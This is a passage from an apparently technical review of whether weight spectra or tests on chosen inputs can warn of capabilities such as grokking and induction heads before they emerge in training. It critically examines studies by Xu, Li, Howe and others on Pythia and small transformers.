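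Balancing takes time, however. In the small-step limit, the imbalance halves every ln 2 / (2ηλ) steps, where η is the learning rate and λ the strength of weight decay. With λ = 0.1, the value used for GPT-3 and Llama, and a learning rate of 0.0003, that is about 11,600 steps. Induction heads form in Pythia within roughly the first 2,000 steps. This halving isn't guaranteed under AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, but Kobayashi and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with it and saw the imbalance vanish faster under stronger decay. They also found the pairs in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 mostly balanced at the end of training. The spectra of separate matrices are thus more dependable late in training than early, when some of their changes may come from rebalancing.

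Weight decay also affects the products. Once the pairs balance, it penalizes the sum of the product's singular values, which pushes the weakest towards zero. *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* (2023) reports that the key and query matrices of small transformers had lower rank under stronger decay, and that the two ranks in a layer rose and fell together. A falling rank may therefore come from weight decay rather than a new mechanism.

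### How much a fuller analysis of the weights recovers

Both arguments concern the singular values of one matrix at one moment, and a monitor can use more. Each singular value comes with an input direction and an output direction, and how these pair up distinguishes the three toy heads, as do the eigenvalues in the table. The Transformer Circuits Thread uses eigenvalues to detect copying, since a positive eigenvalue of the OV circuit, taken as a map from tokens to tokens, means that some mixture of tokens raises its own probability. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model copied. Induction requires both copying and matching tokens through the previous-token head, and the induction heads in the two-layer model had strongly positive eigenvalues for both.

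Eigenvalues can mislead as well. For example, the matrix with rows (−1, 3) and (−2, 4) has positive eigenvalues, 1 and 2, but its first token lowers its own score. The Transformer Circuits Thread warns of such cases and treats positive eigenvalues as strong evidence of copying but not proof.

The asymmetry of a head's QK matrix is also related to what the head does. In GPT-2 small, Li found that heads with more asymmetric QK matrices tended to attend more to the previous token (a rank correlation of 0.47), while heads with more symmetric ones tended to attend more to earlier copies of the same token (−0.59). Li had predicted that induction heads would be asymmetric, but they also tended to be symmetric (−0.50). This makes sense in hindsight, because the previous-token head handles the shift in position, so the induction head only has to match identical tokens.

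Other work studies singular vectors directly. *Beyond Components* (2025) decomposes the QK, OV and feed-forward matrices to study circuits one singular direction at a time, and *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* finds interpretable directions in feed-forward layers without training an auxiliary model. Results for QK matrices are mixed. Li cites earlier work in which singular vectors were interpretable in other matrices but not in QK matrices. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) cites a study that used the first-layer QK matrices of GPT-2 small to explain, without running the model, how it reassembles words split into several tokens.

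*Small Singular Values Matter* reports that in pretrained transformers, wherever singular values depart from the random-matrix prediction, their singular vectors overlap considerably with the main directions of the model's activations, which depend on the input data. These departures occur among the smallest singular values as well as the largest, so a monitor that counts only outliers above the bulk would miss some of what the model has learned.

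Directions that are readable in pretrained models may not be readable while a mechanism is forming. When a component has only just crossed the BBP threshold, its outlier's direction is still mostly noise, and that is when a warning would be most useful.

Comparing checkpoints is the best answer to the rotation argument. If training turns the toy copying head into the permuting one, the spectrum stays at 1, 1, 1, but the difference between the two matrices has singular values of about 1.73, 1.73 and 0. A monitor of changes would therefore detect a large movement, but it could not identify what the head had learned, because the reverse permutation, red → hen → fox → red, would produce the same values. Differences between raw weights, which Xu's method uses, can also include movement that has no effect on the model. For attention heads, computing the differences from products would avoid this,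 as would first balancing each pair, which Kim proposes for gradient scores.

The reply refutes the claim that weights lack the necessary information, since products and directions contain a great deal about what a head does. It is much weaker on timing, because knowing what a head does now from its weights is not enough to predict what it will do 1,000 steps later. Someone must also interpret the directions, either by projecting them onto the vocabulary or by comparing them with a known mechanism.

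### Starting from a named capability

Tests on chosen inputs avoid the mathematical objections, because a rotation or rescaling that doesn't change a model's function doesn't change any score computed from its outputs.

Chosen inputs can also isolate one mechanism. Since the work of Olsson and colleagues, researchers have tested for induction with repeated sequences of random tokens. Only the first copy helps predict the second, so the difference in loss between the copies measures how well the model uses the repetition. Suppose a half-formed induction head lowers the loss by 0.5 nats wherever it applies, and it applies to 1% of the tokens in ordinary text. It then lowers the average loss on that text by 0.005 nats, which normal fluctuations could easily hide. On the second copy of a random sequence, it lowers the loss by the full 0.5 nats.

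An alarm that means only "something is forming" can hardly be false, since a large model is always learning something. Naming the capability makes it possible for the alarm to be wrong. Howe can measure false alarms for induction because the mechanism is known well enough to build runs in which induction is blocked. There is no equivalent way to block "some new capability".

The warning comes early because the test looks for a precursor of the capability. Previous-token attention is a required step in the standard induction circuit, not just something that tends to accompany induction. Testing for it gave useful notice in Howe's small language models. By contrast, a spectral probe that needed no labels failed its confirmation test in the grokking experiments, raising alarms in runs that never developed the capability.

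The main weakness of this approach, as Howe acknowledges, is that most capabilities of concern have no known precursor. Researchers found the precursor to induction by analyzing models that already had induction heads, which isn't possible for a capability no model has yet shown. Howe's benchmark can score a proposed precursor, but finding one still requires interpretability research. Developers of the largest models also have only one run at each scale and no blocked version to compare it with, so Howe considers a library of blocked runs the most useful thing they could adopt from this work.

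Even a known precursor may cover only one route to a capability. The alternative induction circuit works without a previous-token head, so an alarm based on previous-token attention would miss it. Developers could look for a known precursor in the weights, for instance with composition scores, instead of testing for it. They would not have to choose inputs, but they would still need to know the mechanism.

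### Where the three views part

The disagreement comes down to five points:

- Timing. If weights suffice, their spectra must change well before the capability appears, by a rule fixed in advance. Li's account predicts that the change comes with the capability or after it. Howe expects a useful lead only from a precursor that the capability depends on.
- Specificity. A weight-only alarm covers capabilities that nobody has named, but it may not show which one is forming, and its false-alarm rate is hard to define. Chosen inputs solve both problems for the capabilities on the list and do nothing for the rest.
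- Superposition and scale. Large models can store more features than a layer has dimensions, in overlapping directions, a condition known as superposition. Outlier counts work best when a capability depends on a few strong directions, and they may fail if it is spread over many weak ones. For Howe's approach, it is uncertain whether precursors found in two-layer models play the same role in models with a hundred layers.
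- Optimizer effects. Weight decay, the learning rate and the choice of optimizer all shape a spectrum. A weight-only monitor needs a baseline that separates their effects from learning. Tests on inputs avoid that problem, but a change of training settings can still alter the interval between precursor and capability.
- Value beside ordinary tests. Developers already track the loss and run evaluations throughout training. Weight monitoring is worth adding only if it catches something those miss, or catches it sooner, and a precursor test has to meet the same standard.

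## Does the signal come first? Small models that learn suddenly

Grokking is the clearest test of whether the signal comes first, because the capability appears suddenly at a known step. In the standard experiment, a small transformer learns modular arithmetic, such as adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by 97. There are 9,409 possible sums, and the model trains on half of them. It learns these within a few hundred steps, but its accuracy on the other half stays low for a few thousand more and then rises sharply. Researchers can switch off weight decay to produce comparison runs that never grok.

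Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, trained two-layer models with about 290,000 parameters on six such operations, using three random seeds for each. Xu dated grokking to the first step at which test accuracy reached 90%. Under strong weight decay, four of the operations grokked, on average between steps 1,900 and 3,400, and two never did.

### The clearest lead belongs to a signal that needs data

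One signal rose before accuracy in all 12 grokking runs. Xu calls it the commutator defect, and it measures how much the order of two training steps matters. Starting from the current weights, the program takes one step on a batch of examples A and then one on a batch B. It goes back to the same starting point, takes the steps in the opposite order, and compares the two end points:

defect = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖ηg_A‖ × ‖ηg_B‖).

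Here θ_AB and θ_BA are the two sets of final weights, η is the step size, and g_A and g_B are the gradients on the two batches. If the slope of the loss were constant nearby, the order of the batches wouldn't matter and the defect would be zero. A large defect means the loss surface is strongly curved.

Xu's alarm goes off when the defect exceeds both 20 and ten times its early baseline. It went off 600 to 1,600 steps before grokking, 1,117 on average. But each measurement takes four passes through the model with labeled training examples, so the defect can't be computed from the weights alone. It also grew to 30 to 50 times its baseline on the two operations that never grokked, so it isn't specific to grokking. Early in training, those runs looked the same as the ones that later grokked.

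In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, Xu repeated the measurement on two other tasks. In the Dyck task, a model tracks the nesting depth of bracket strings. In the SCAN benchmark, it translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The defect rose first in all 15 Dyck runs that grokked and in 11 of the 12 SCAN runs. The remaining SCAN run grokked without this warning.

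The size of the lead depends heavily on how one dates the capability. Xu used two definitions for the same settings and seeds, the first step with 95% test accuracy and the first with 98% accuracy held for three evaluations in a row:

| Task and seed | Alarm | 95% reached | Lead | 98% held | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck, 42 | 200 | 600 | 400 | 2,900 | 2,700 |
| Dyck, 137 | 200 | 1,400 | 1,200 | 4,400 | 4,200 |
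| Dyck, 2024 | 200 | 1,000 | 800 | 7,500 | 7,300 |
| SCAN, 42 | 700 | 3,000 | 2,300 | 6,500 | 5,800 |
| SCAN, 137 | 1,700 | 4,000 | 2,300 | 7,000 | 5,300 |
| SCAN, 2024 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 1,500 | 7,200 | 6,200 |

The alarm went off at step 200 in all three Dyck runs, although they grokked at quite different times, so a developer couldn't have used it to predict which run would grok first. The defect was measured every 100 steps and the baseline is the median of the first three readings, so the alarm went off while the baseline was still being set.

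Xu also reports that the lead grows faster than the time to grokking, following a power law with an exponent of 1.18 on SCAN, and argues that the signal is therefore most useful in slow training runs. However, any alarm that fires at about the same early step in every run will also produce an exponent above 1. The SCAN models grokked between steps 1,700 and 115,000. An alarm fixed at step 1,000 would have led by 700 steps in the fastest run and by 114,000 in the slowest, which gives an exponent of about 1.21, close to the one Xu reports.

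Xu's experiments that interfered with training give better evidence that the defect is connected to learning. Partly confining the gradient to the main directions of past weight movement, which suppresses the sideways movement where the curvature lies, delayed grokking in modular arithmetic. The same restriction along random directions had little effect. When Xu pushed the weights along the defect's own direction, all 27 models still grokked at about the usual time, but a similar push on the Dyck task roughly halved the time to grokking. This suggests that the defect reflects something training has to go through, but the defect is still not a weight-only warning.

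### When the weight-only signals moved

The spectral-edge papers report that the singular values change 600 to 1,700 steps before grokking, but this range appears to combine two different signals. The lead of 600 to 1,600 steps in modular arithmetic is for the commutator defect. The 1,700 comes from a single addition run, in which the gap between the second and third singular values of a query matrix began to shrink at step 1,400 and the model grokked at step 3,100.

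Unlike the defect, that gap can be measured without data. In the addition run, the two largest singular values became nearly equal at step 1,700, the defect rose at step 2,000, and one singular value became dominant at step 2,800, which was 300 steps before grokking. Xu reports the same order of events in all 12 grokking runs but gives the steps for only this one. On Dyck and SCAN, however, the largest singular value separated from the others only after the models had grokked, and Xu concludes that weight decay acting on a model that already generalises caused the separation there.

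Another weight-only measure is the share of the weights' total movement since initialisation that lies along a single direction. It peaked before grokking in modular arithmetic, but on SCAN it kept rising through the transition and afterwards. In one Dyck run it peaked at step 600, which was 2,300 steps before grokking by the 98% definition but the same step as grokking by the 95% definition.

The weight-only signal with the best record on Dyck and SCAN is the size of W_Q W_K − W_K W_Q, where W_Q and W_K are a layer's query and key matrices. Its decline stalled briefly before grokking in five of the six runs and at the same step as grokking in the sixth. But the stall came at step 600 in every Dyck run and step 1,500 in every SCAN run, regardless of when grokking occurred, and it can be recognised only after the decline resumes. The measure can also change while the model's behaviour stays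 the same, because it uses the separate query and key matrices.

That leaves the spectral-edge method, which uses recent weight changes. For grokking, Xu tracks the difference between the second and third eigenvalues of the Gram matrix (the squared singular values). This gap separates grokking runs from others well. Xu did 36 runs, covering the six arithmetic operations with and without weight decay, with three seeds each. The gap shrank by a factor of 15 to 110 in all 12 runs that grokked, and in only 1 of the 24 that didn't, at step 41,700.

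Eighteen of those 24 controls had no weight decay, and since weight decay itself drives the edge, they differ from the grokking runs in more than the outcome. The fairer comparison is with the six runs that had the same weight decay but an operation the model never learned to generalise, and the one exception is among them. (In the earlier paper, Xu counted one exception among the runs without weight decay, and none appears there in the later count. The two analyses used windows of different lengths, which may be why.)

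The timing is much less clear than the separation. For the 36 runs, Xu compared the gap early in training with the gap after grokking, which can't show whether the gap changed before the model grokked. For the Dyck and SCAN runs, Xu compared the gap's highest value before grokking with its value at the grokking step. The gap fell 33-fold on average for Dyck and 43-fold for SCAN, and Xu describes the fall as happening during the transition. The Dyck runs varied widely, with two falling about 48-fold and one 4.5-fold.

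A decline measured from a peak to the grokking step must begin before grokking, so in that sense it comes first. Xu makes the stronger claim that changes in the gap preceded grokking in all 24 runs with weight decay. But the highest value before grokking can be identified only after the model has grokked. A live monitor would need a rule for deciding when the gap had started to fall for good. Xu doesn't give one for these runs, so there is no lead time to compare with the defect's 1,117 steps.

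The checkpoints are also too sparse to show whether the signal comes before grokking. With a window of three differences and a checkpoint every 200 steps, each measurement on the Dyck models spans 600 steps, and one of those models grokked at step 600. Xu retrained that model with a checkpoint every 50 steps, and one SCAN model with a checkpoint every 100. In both, the gap oscillated instead of falling steadily, and Xu suspects that sparser checkpoints smooth out such oscillations.

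The eigenvalue gap depends on the size of the weight changes as well as their pattern. Eigenvalues grow with the square of the changes' length, so if every weight change in the window became 6.3 times shorter, the gap would shrink 40-fold, while the ratios between singular values would stay the same. On Dyck and SCAN, the ratio at the edge stayed between about 2 and 6, without the sharp spikes that Xu's theory predicts for much larger models. Part of the decline in the gap may therefore reflect slowing training, which a plot of update sizes would show just as well.

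### Two language models and the choice of window

Xu's two language models don't grok, so their runs test whether the spectral edge changes before the loss on held-out text does, not before a new capability appears. The smaller model, with 51 million parameters, was trained on a collection of children's stories called TinyStories. In its four runs, Xu tracked the ratio of the second to the third singular value of the weight changes.

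The ratio went through the same three phases in every run. It rose from about 1.2 between steps 1,000 and 5,000, while the model made 70% to 80% of its total improvement on held-out text. It then stayed near its peak, which was between 1.58 and 1.91 depending on the seed, until about step 7,000. Finally, it collapsed to below 1.20 at step 7,500, give or take 300. Rapid learning ended 0 to 200 steps later, when the held-out loss levelled off, which Xu regards as simultaneous with the collapse given the width of the window.

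Xu reports a correlation of 0.94 between the ratio and the held-out loss during the collapse. That figure uses the ratio's own turning points to mark the collapse phase, and the correlation is 0.64 with a fixed threshold instead. Two quantities that both fall over about ten checkpoints will correlate strongly whether or not they are related.

To find out which moves first, Xu removed the slow trend from both series, shifted one against the other, and looked for the shift that gave the strongest correlation. The second model in this test is GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, which Xu first trained on one set of web text and then on another. The answer changes with the number of weight differences in the window:

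| Model | Window | Steps covered | Singular values in the ratio | Correlation (size) | Which moves first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 10 | 2,000 | 2nd / 3rd | 0.74 | Loss, by 200 steps |
| TinyStories | 15 | 3,000 | 2nd / 3rd | 0.09 | Loss, by 400 steps |
| TinyStories | 20 | 4,000 | 2nd / 3rd | 0.55 | Edge, by 200 steps |
| TinyStories | 25 | 5,000 | 2nd / 3rd | 0.15 | Edge, by 800 steps |
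| GPT-2 | 10 | 2,000 | 3rd / 4th | 0.87 | Loss, by 200 steps |
| GPT-2 | 20 | 4,000 | 1st / 2nd | 0.80 | Neither |
| GPT-2 | 30 | 6,000 | 1st / 2nd | 0.88 | Edge, by 400 steps |

The longest lead in the table, 800 steps, has a correlation of only 0.15, which is very weak. The TinyStories rows also seem to describe a single seed, because the value for a window of ten matches the one listed for seed 42. With that window, the loss moved before the edge in all four seeds, and the correlations for the other three were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.19. A simpler measure of the weight changes, their average drift, tracked the loss better than the edge did in two of the four seeds.

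Xu attributes the reversal to longer windows covering more of the training history. But averaging over more of the past should make a signal appear later, not earlier. A window of ten differences ending now is centred five checkpoints ago, and a window of 30 is centred 15 ago.

The reversal could come from how the windows are dated. Xu's definition labels each window by its first difference. If the lag calculation does the same, a window of 20 labelled step 4,000 contains weight changes up to step 8,000, and longer windows extend further past their labels. An edge that appears to lead a change in the loss by 200 steps could then be computed only 3,800 steps after that change. The GPT-2 results suggest otherwise. There, the edge reacted at about the step when the training data changed, whereas dating windows by their start would have made the reaction appear up to ten checkpoints too early.

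If the windows are dated by their end, the lead is real, but the rows of the table cover different stretches of training. The first ten-reading window for GPT-2 ends at step 15,800, before the data changes at step 17,800, while the first 30-reading window ends after the change, at step 19,800. Only 30 readings remain, and they track a different ratio. The window, the ratio and the stretch of training all change at once, so the table can't show which of them reverses the order.

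Xu also ran Granger tests on GPT-2, which check whether the past of one series helps predict another series better than that series' own past does alone. With a window of 10, the loss predicted the edge far better than the edge predicted the loss. With 20, the edge predicted the loss (p = 0.002), but the loss did not predict the edge. With 30, where the edge leads by 400 steps in the table, each predicted the other. The evidence that the loss predicted the edge was statistically stronger (p = 0.003 against 0.032), but the edge improved predictions of the loss by more than the loss improved predictions of the edge. The part of the edge that the loss doesn't explain still helped predict the loss with windows of 10 and 20, which also favours the edge as a predictor. Xu cautions that these tests have little power with about 50 checkpoints.

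Anyone monitoring a live run has to choose the window before seeing the result. Whether the edge leads or trails depends on that choice, so these experiments don't establish that weight changes come first in language models.

### What other researchers found

*Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (Wang, Ying and Kanamori, 2026) is the closest comparison, and it also studies two-layer transformers trained on modular addition. Its method is spectral, but it uses the model's outputs instead of its weights. At each step, the method records the log-probability that the model gives to the correct answer on 100 fixed training examples, and summarises these values as 19 quantiles. It then fits a linear rule over a short window of training to predict each summary from the one before it. The signal is the residual, which is the fitted rule's error over that window.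 The method raises an alarm when the residual exceeds ten times the run's baseline in two consecutive windows.

On fresh seeds, the chosen rule caught 4 of 5 grokking runs, with a median lead of 1,068 steps (95% confidence interval 142 to 2,426). It also raised false alarms in 6 of the 12 runs that didn't grok. A laxer rule caught all five grokking runs but raised false alarms in 11 of the 12 others, while a stricter one caught two and raised three false alarms. On another set of seeds, the chosen rule raised almost no alarms and caught no grokking runs. Wang and colleagues describe the residual as a signal for localising the transition, not "a universal early-warning predictor".

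The lead of about 1,000 steps is close to that of Xu's commutator defect, in similar models on similar tasks. This makes it more credible that something measurable changes well before accuracy does. Both measurements, however, used training examples and their answers.

Howe comes nearest to testing a weight-only signal independently, using 466 grokking runs on modular arithmetic and on images of handwritten digits. In the image runs, the overall size of the weights forecast grokking well under the usual training recipe. When Howe changed the recipe, for example by holding the size of the weights fixed, the median lead fell to zero. The label-free spectral probe that failed Howe's confirmation test had shown a lead of 34,200 steps in its first validation, but it was mostly detecting the changes to the recipe rather than the approach of grokking. Xu's gap has not had a comparable test.

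### How far this carries to a large run

The results for the eigenvalue gap and the spectral edge all come from Xu's preprints. The work on Dyck and SCAN extends the findings to new tasks and architectures, but it reuses Xu's measures and thresholds. No other group seems to have published a replication of the gap's timing.

Xu also knew how the runs turned out when choosing how to analyse them. The windows are 10 or 20 differences for modular arithmetic, 3 for Dyck, 5 for SCAN and 10 to 30 for the language models. Xu had a practical reason for using short windows, since some Dyck models grokked after only three checkpoints, but a developer can't shorten the window to suit an event that hasn't happened yet. The rule for locating the edge also changed. In the small models, Xu weights each ratio by the size of its singular value, because otherwise the rule would pick chance ratios among the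 smallest values.

The small-model runs also used stronger weight decay than the 0.1 common for large language models, with 1.0 in most of the grokking runs and 0.5 in the TinyStories runs. Xu tested one slower setting with a weight decay of 0.1, a lower learning rate and a third layer, where grokking on addition took about 570,000 steps. In both runs of this setting, the commutator defect rose about 558,000 steps before grokking. That lead would be 98% of the time to grokking, although Xu lists it as 55%. If 98% is right, the defect rose near step 12,000, and a developer would have waited more than half a million steps with no indication of when the capability would arrive.

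## Does the signal come first? Language-model checkpoints

Language-model checkpoints allow a more realistic test than grokking, and induction is the best capability to test because researchers know when it appears. In the Pythia models, it appears after about 2 billion tokens of text. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters through training and found that induction heads emerged soon after this point in most of them. In the models that Olsson and colleagues studied, the heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

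When induction heads form seems to depend more on the training settings than on the model. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) reports that a simple equation combining batch size and context size (the length of text a model reads at once) predicts when they form, and that model size makes no difference. Howe found that five Pythia runs, which share both settings, all acquired induction at the same token count. A developer could therefore estimate the timing before training starts. Because the Pythia runs share these settings, together they provide little more than one observation of that timing.

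### What the checkpoints can resolve

Each Pythia step processes 2.1 million tokens, so induction appears at about step 1,000. The suite has checkpoints at step 0, at powers of two up to step 512, and then at every thousandth step up to 143,000. Induction forms almost entirely between steps 512 and 1,000, where there are no checkpoints and the total number of tokens processed roughly doubles. Howe's score for induction attention, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.019 at step 512 and 0.93 at step 1,000.

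Suppose induction forms at step 750. A weight signal that appears at step 520 leads it by 230 steps, and one that appears at step 990 trails it by 240. Both first show up in the checkpoint at step 1,000, so we can't tell from the public checkpoints whether a signal was a useful warning or came too late.

The checkpoint spacing is worst for capabilities that form this early. The gap between steps 512 and 1,000 is about half of all training up to step 1,000, whereas for a capability that forms at step 50,000, the gap between checkpoints is 2% of the training so far. Other model families are no better for studying induction. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, notes that the first public checkpoint comes at 2 billion tokens for OLMo 1B and at 20 billion for OLMoE, a related model. OLMoE already has induction heads by then.

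### Li's history of the previous-token head

Li used the Pythia checkpoints to test directly whether the weights change first. Before downloading any checkpoints, Li wrote down three questions: whether the spectral pattern of a previous-token head appears before the head's behaviour, whether the other heads change before or after, and whether anyone could pick out the future previous-token head from its weights.

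Li's main measures all describe a head's QK matrix:

- The antisymmetric share. Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric part, which gives token A attending to token B the same score as B attending to A, and an antisymmetric part, which changes sign when the two tokens swap places. The measure is the Frobenius norm of the antisymmetric part divided by that of the whole matrix.
- The rotational share. An eigenvalue with an imaginary part means that the matrix rotates some pair of directions as well as stretching them. The measure adds up the sizes of the imaginary parts and divides by the sum of the sizes of the eigenvalues.
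- The rotary-phase share, which exists only in models with rotary position embeddings. The part of the score that depends on distance consists of cosine terms, which are the same for a token one place back and one place ahead, and sine terms, which have opposite signs for the two. The measure is the sine terms' share of these weights.

A random head scores about 0.71, 0.61 and 0.50 on the three measures, and a highly ordered head can have similar scores. For example, the toy permutation red → fox → hen → red, treated as a QK matrix, has an antisymmetric share of 0.71 and a rotational share of 0.58. The measures are therefore more useful for comparing heads within a model than for deciding whether a head has learned anything.

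Li computed them at 22 checkpoints each of Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m, and also tested what the heads did on real inputs. Up to about 0.5 billion tokens (step 256), every head had random values and none attended noticeably to the previous token. The composition score between the head that would become the previous-token head and those that would become induction heads was also at its baseline.

Then the circuit formed within one or two checkpoints. The table combines Li's measurements with Howe's for the two checkpoints on either side of the gap:

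| Quantity | Needs inputs? | Step 512 | Step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token attention (Li) | Yes | 0.37 | 0.95 |
| Rank of that head by rotary-phase share (Li) | No | Bottom 4% | Top 10% |
| Induction attention (Howe) | Yes | 0.019 | 0.93 |
| Advantage on repeated text (Howe) | Yes | 0.022 nats | 9.7 nats |

Li concludes that the spectral pattern and the behaviour appear together, with neither leading at this resolution. Li describes the resolution as half a doubling of training time, but the available checkpoints make it a full doubling here. If anything, the step-512 column suggests that the behaviour came first. The head was already attending to the previous token well above its starting level of 0.01, while its rank was still near the bottom. Howe separately measured previous-token attention at step 512 and also found 0.37. The only quantity in the table that signalled induction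 one checkpoint early was the one that required running the model on inputs.

The jump in rank is also less dramatic than it looks, because the head's rotary-phase share rose only from 0.500 to 0.578 over all of training. Early in training, a small change could therefore carry it past most other heads. Its low rank at step 512 is odd, because two randomly chosen heads would both fall in the bottom 4% less than 0.2% of the time. Perhaps a low rank is an early sign. But Li chose these heads by looking at the finished models, and about 15 of Pythia-410m's 384 heads fall in the bottom 4% at any checkpoint.

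The third stage lasted from about 4 billion tokens to the end of training at 300 billion. The median head's rotational share fell from 0.61 to 0.395 in one model and 0.453 in the other, while the previous-token heads kept theirs. The previous-token heads therefore became distinctive largely because the typical head changed and they did not. In Pythia-410m, the typical head ended 11 standard deviations below random matrices with the same singular values, while the strongest previous-token heads ranged from 0.1 below to 5 above. An alarm triggered by departures from randomness on this measure would have flagged ordinary heads and missed some of the heads that induction depends on.

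Li asked in advance whether the spectrum could be used for prediction, and the result was negative. Before the circuit formed, the spectrum did not reliably identify the head that would later attend to the previous token. Li had to find that head in the final checkpoint and trace it back through earlier ones, which is impossible during a live run.

The two models behind these results were trained on the same text in the same order, so their close agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent runs would be. A run with denser checkpoints could settle the order of events. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) describes a 14-million-parameter Pythia model trained from scratch, with a checkpoint every 100 steps for the first 20,000, because the public checkpoints were too sparse. Nobody seems to have published Li's measures for a run like that.

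### The pattern depends on how the model encodes position

In finished models, the weights identify previous-token heads fairly well, provided one knows how the model represents position. Li took the five strongest previous-token heads in each of seven models and ranked them by rotational share against all the other heads in the same model:

| Model | Position encoding | Median percentile of the five heads |
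|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | Learned vectors | 14 |
| GPT-2 small | Learned vectors | 21 |
| OPT 1.3B | Learned vectors | 23 |
| BLOOM 1b1 | Distance penalty on scores (ALiBi) | 26 |
| Llama 3 8B | Rotary, all dimensions | 79 |
| Pythia 1.4B | Rotary, a quarter of dimensions | 85 |
| Pythia 410m | Rotary, a quarter of dimensions | 89 |

The two groups don't overlap. With seven models, that would happen by chance one time in 35, the strongest result possible with such a small sample. Only one model uses ALiBi, and only one uses full rotary encoding.

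The difference comes from how each model handles position. A model with learned position vectors can find the previous token by matching neighbouring vectors, which a symmetric matrix can do. ALiBi adds position directly to the attention scores, so the QK matrix doesn't have to represent it. A rotary model has to use rotations to favour the previous token, and these produce complex eigenvalues.

The rotational part of these heads also contributes to induction in fully trained rotary models. Li removed the sine terms from one head at a time, and in all three rotary models the removal that harmed induction most was from one of the top two previous-token heads. That removal raised the loss on the induction test from 0.52 to 2.24 nats in Pythia-410m and from 0.30 to 0.91 in Llama 3.

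A monitor for a new model would therefore need a baseline for its position encoding, and ideally for its whole design. Li warns that in models without rotary embeddings, averaging these measures over all heads is misleading, and that the signal appears only in the profile of the strongest heads. During training, nobody knows yet which heads will be strongest.

### Blocking the expected route

Even if a finished model depends on a pattern, training might have succeeded without it. To test this, Li trained two-layer attention-only models on a task that requires induction. Each sequence follows a new random rule for which token comes after which, so the model can work out the rule only from earlier tokens in that sequence. One token in ten is noise.

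Some models trained freely. Others paid a penalty that drove either the antisymmetric part of every QK matrix or the sine terms almost to zero. Li used five random seeds per arm:

| Position encoding | Part suppressed | Average step at which induction formed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | None | 600 | |
| Learned | Antisymmetric part | 1,740 | 2.9 times |
| Rotary | None | 940 | |
| Rotary | Sine terms | About 1,300 | 1.4 times |
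| Rotary | Antisymmetric part | About 1,560 | 1.7 times |

Every model reached the same final performance. Li had expected the penalties to have different effects, and calls the long delay in the learned-position models the largest surprise. The delays are clear even with so few seeds. In two of the three comparisons with unpenalised runs, every penalised run was slower than every unpenalised one. In the third, which tested the penalty on the sine terms, the two groups overlapped slightly.

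The rotary models still formed previous-token heads under both penalties. With the sine terms suppressed, the head had a rotary-phase share of 0.005 and still attended most strongly one place back. Cosine terms can't distinguish one place back from one place ahead, but a language model can't attend to later tokens, so the previous token still gets the most attention. With the antisymmetric part suppressed, the head relied on the sine terms, and its bias toward the previous token looked the same as in the free models.

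An alarm based on only one of the patterns would have missed all five runs in which training couldn't use that pattern, although each of those models learned induction. Watching both measures would help somewhat, because each penalty left the other pattern available. But in the rotary models without an antisymmetric part, the rotary-phase share was only 0.52, barely above the random value of 0.50.

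No developer penalises these patterns, and the free runs took the same route each time, so the miss rate in ordinary training could be much lower. But the usual route is easy to change. Li cites companion work in which gentle encouragement, without any ban, moved learned-position models to the symmetric solution with a delay of only 1.3 times. The route also differs with scale. Small learned-position models reached an antisymmetric solution when trained freely, while the previous-token heads in the finished learned-position language models are closer to symmetric. A detector calibrated on the small models would test for the wrong pattern in the larger ones.

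### A spectrum that settles early

Li followed individual heads. Another question is whether whole spectra still change enough later in training to signal anything. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Stability of Singular Distribution*, one of the few peer-reviewed papers on the question. They trained GPT-2 models with 124 and 355 million parameters and LLaMA models with 0.5 and 2 billion. They divided each matrix's singular values by their sum, to compare only the shape of the spectrum, and measured how much that shape changed from one step to the next.

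In GPT-2 small, the movement peaked at about 0.01 during the first 1,000 steps, while the loss fell from about 10 to 4. The movement then dropped to about 0.0001 and stayed low, just as the loss began its long, slow decline. The weights kept changing, but the spectra, measured by cosine similarity, were close to their final shape long before the matrices were. The same pattern appeared in the larger models, under several learning-rate schedules and with two optimizers. Since the spectrum settled at the same time as the loss slowed, it could not have been used to predict the slowdown either.

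The shape of the spectrum may settle for a reason that has little to do with capabilities. Zhang and colleagues argue that if the size of each update is limited and the weights keep growing, each update changes the weights by a smaller proportion, so the shape has to settle. They prove this for a single attention head trained without weight decay, assuming the weights grow at every step. That assumption doesn't always hold in real runs. Conjecture found that in most Pythia models, the norms of the feed-forward matrices rose, peaked at around steps 20,000 to 40,000 and then fell.

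For capabilities that form late, the result is a problem for any monitor that summarises the whole spectrum. It is less of a problem for one that counts outliers, because a single new outlier hardly affects the overall shape. For example, if the singular values of a random matrix of side 768 fill the range from 0 to 2 and the largest climbs to 3, the normalised spectrum moves by only about 0.0015 in total, and its cosine similarity with the old one stays above 0.999. If the climb takes 100 steps, the movement is about 0.000015 per step, well below the background movement that Zhang and colleagues measured. A spectrum could therefore look settled on their measure while an important new direction emerged.

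In Conjecture's study of Pythia models from 19 million to 1.3 billion parameters, the feed-forward matrices changed first. Their entries went from a bell curve to a heavier-tailed distribution within the first few thousand steps. Their singular values had reorganised into a power law by step 1,000, the first checkpoint in the analysis. Induction falls in the same interval between checkpoints, so the order of these two changes is unresolved. The attention input matrices shifted at around step 20,000, about 20 times later than induction.

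The early shift may have little to do with any particular ability. Conjecture suggests that the weights could be adapting to the statistics of text, in which a few words are very common and most are rare. A monitor triggered by the change from a bell curve to heavy tails would raise an alarm at roughly the same time in every run, whatever the model was learning.

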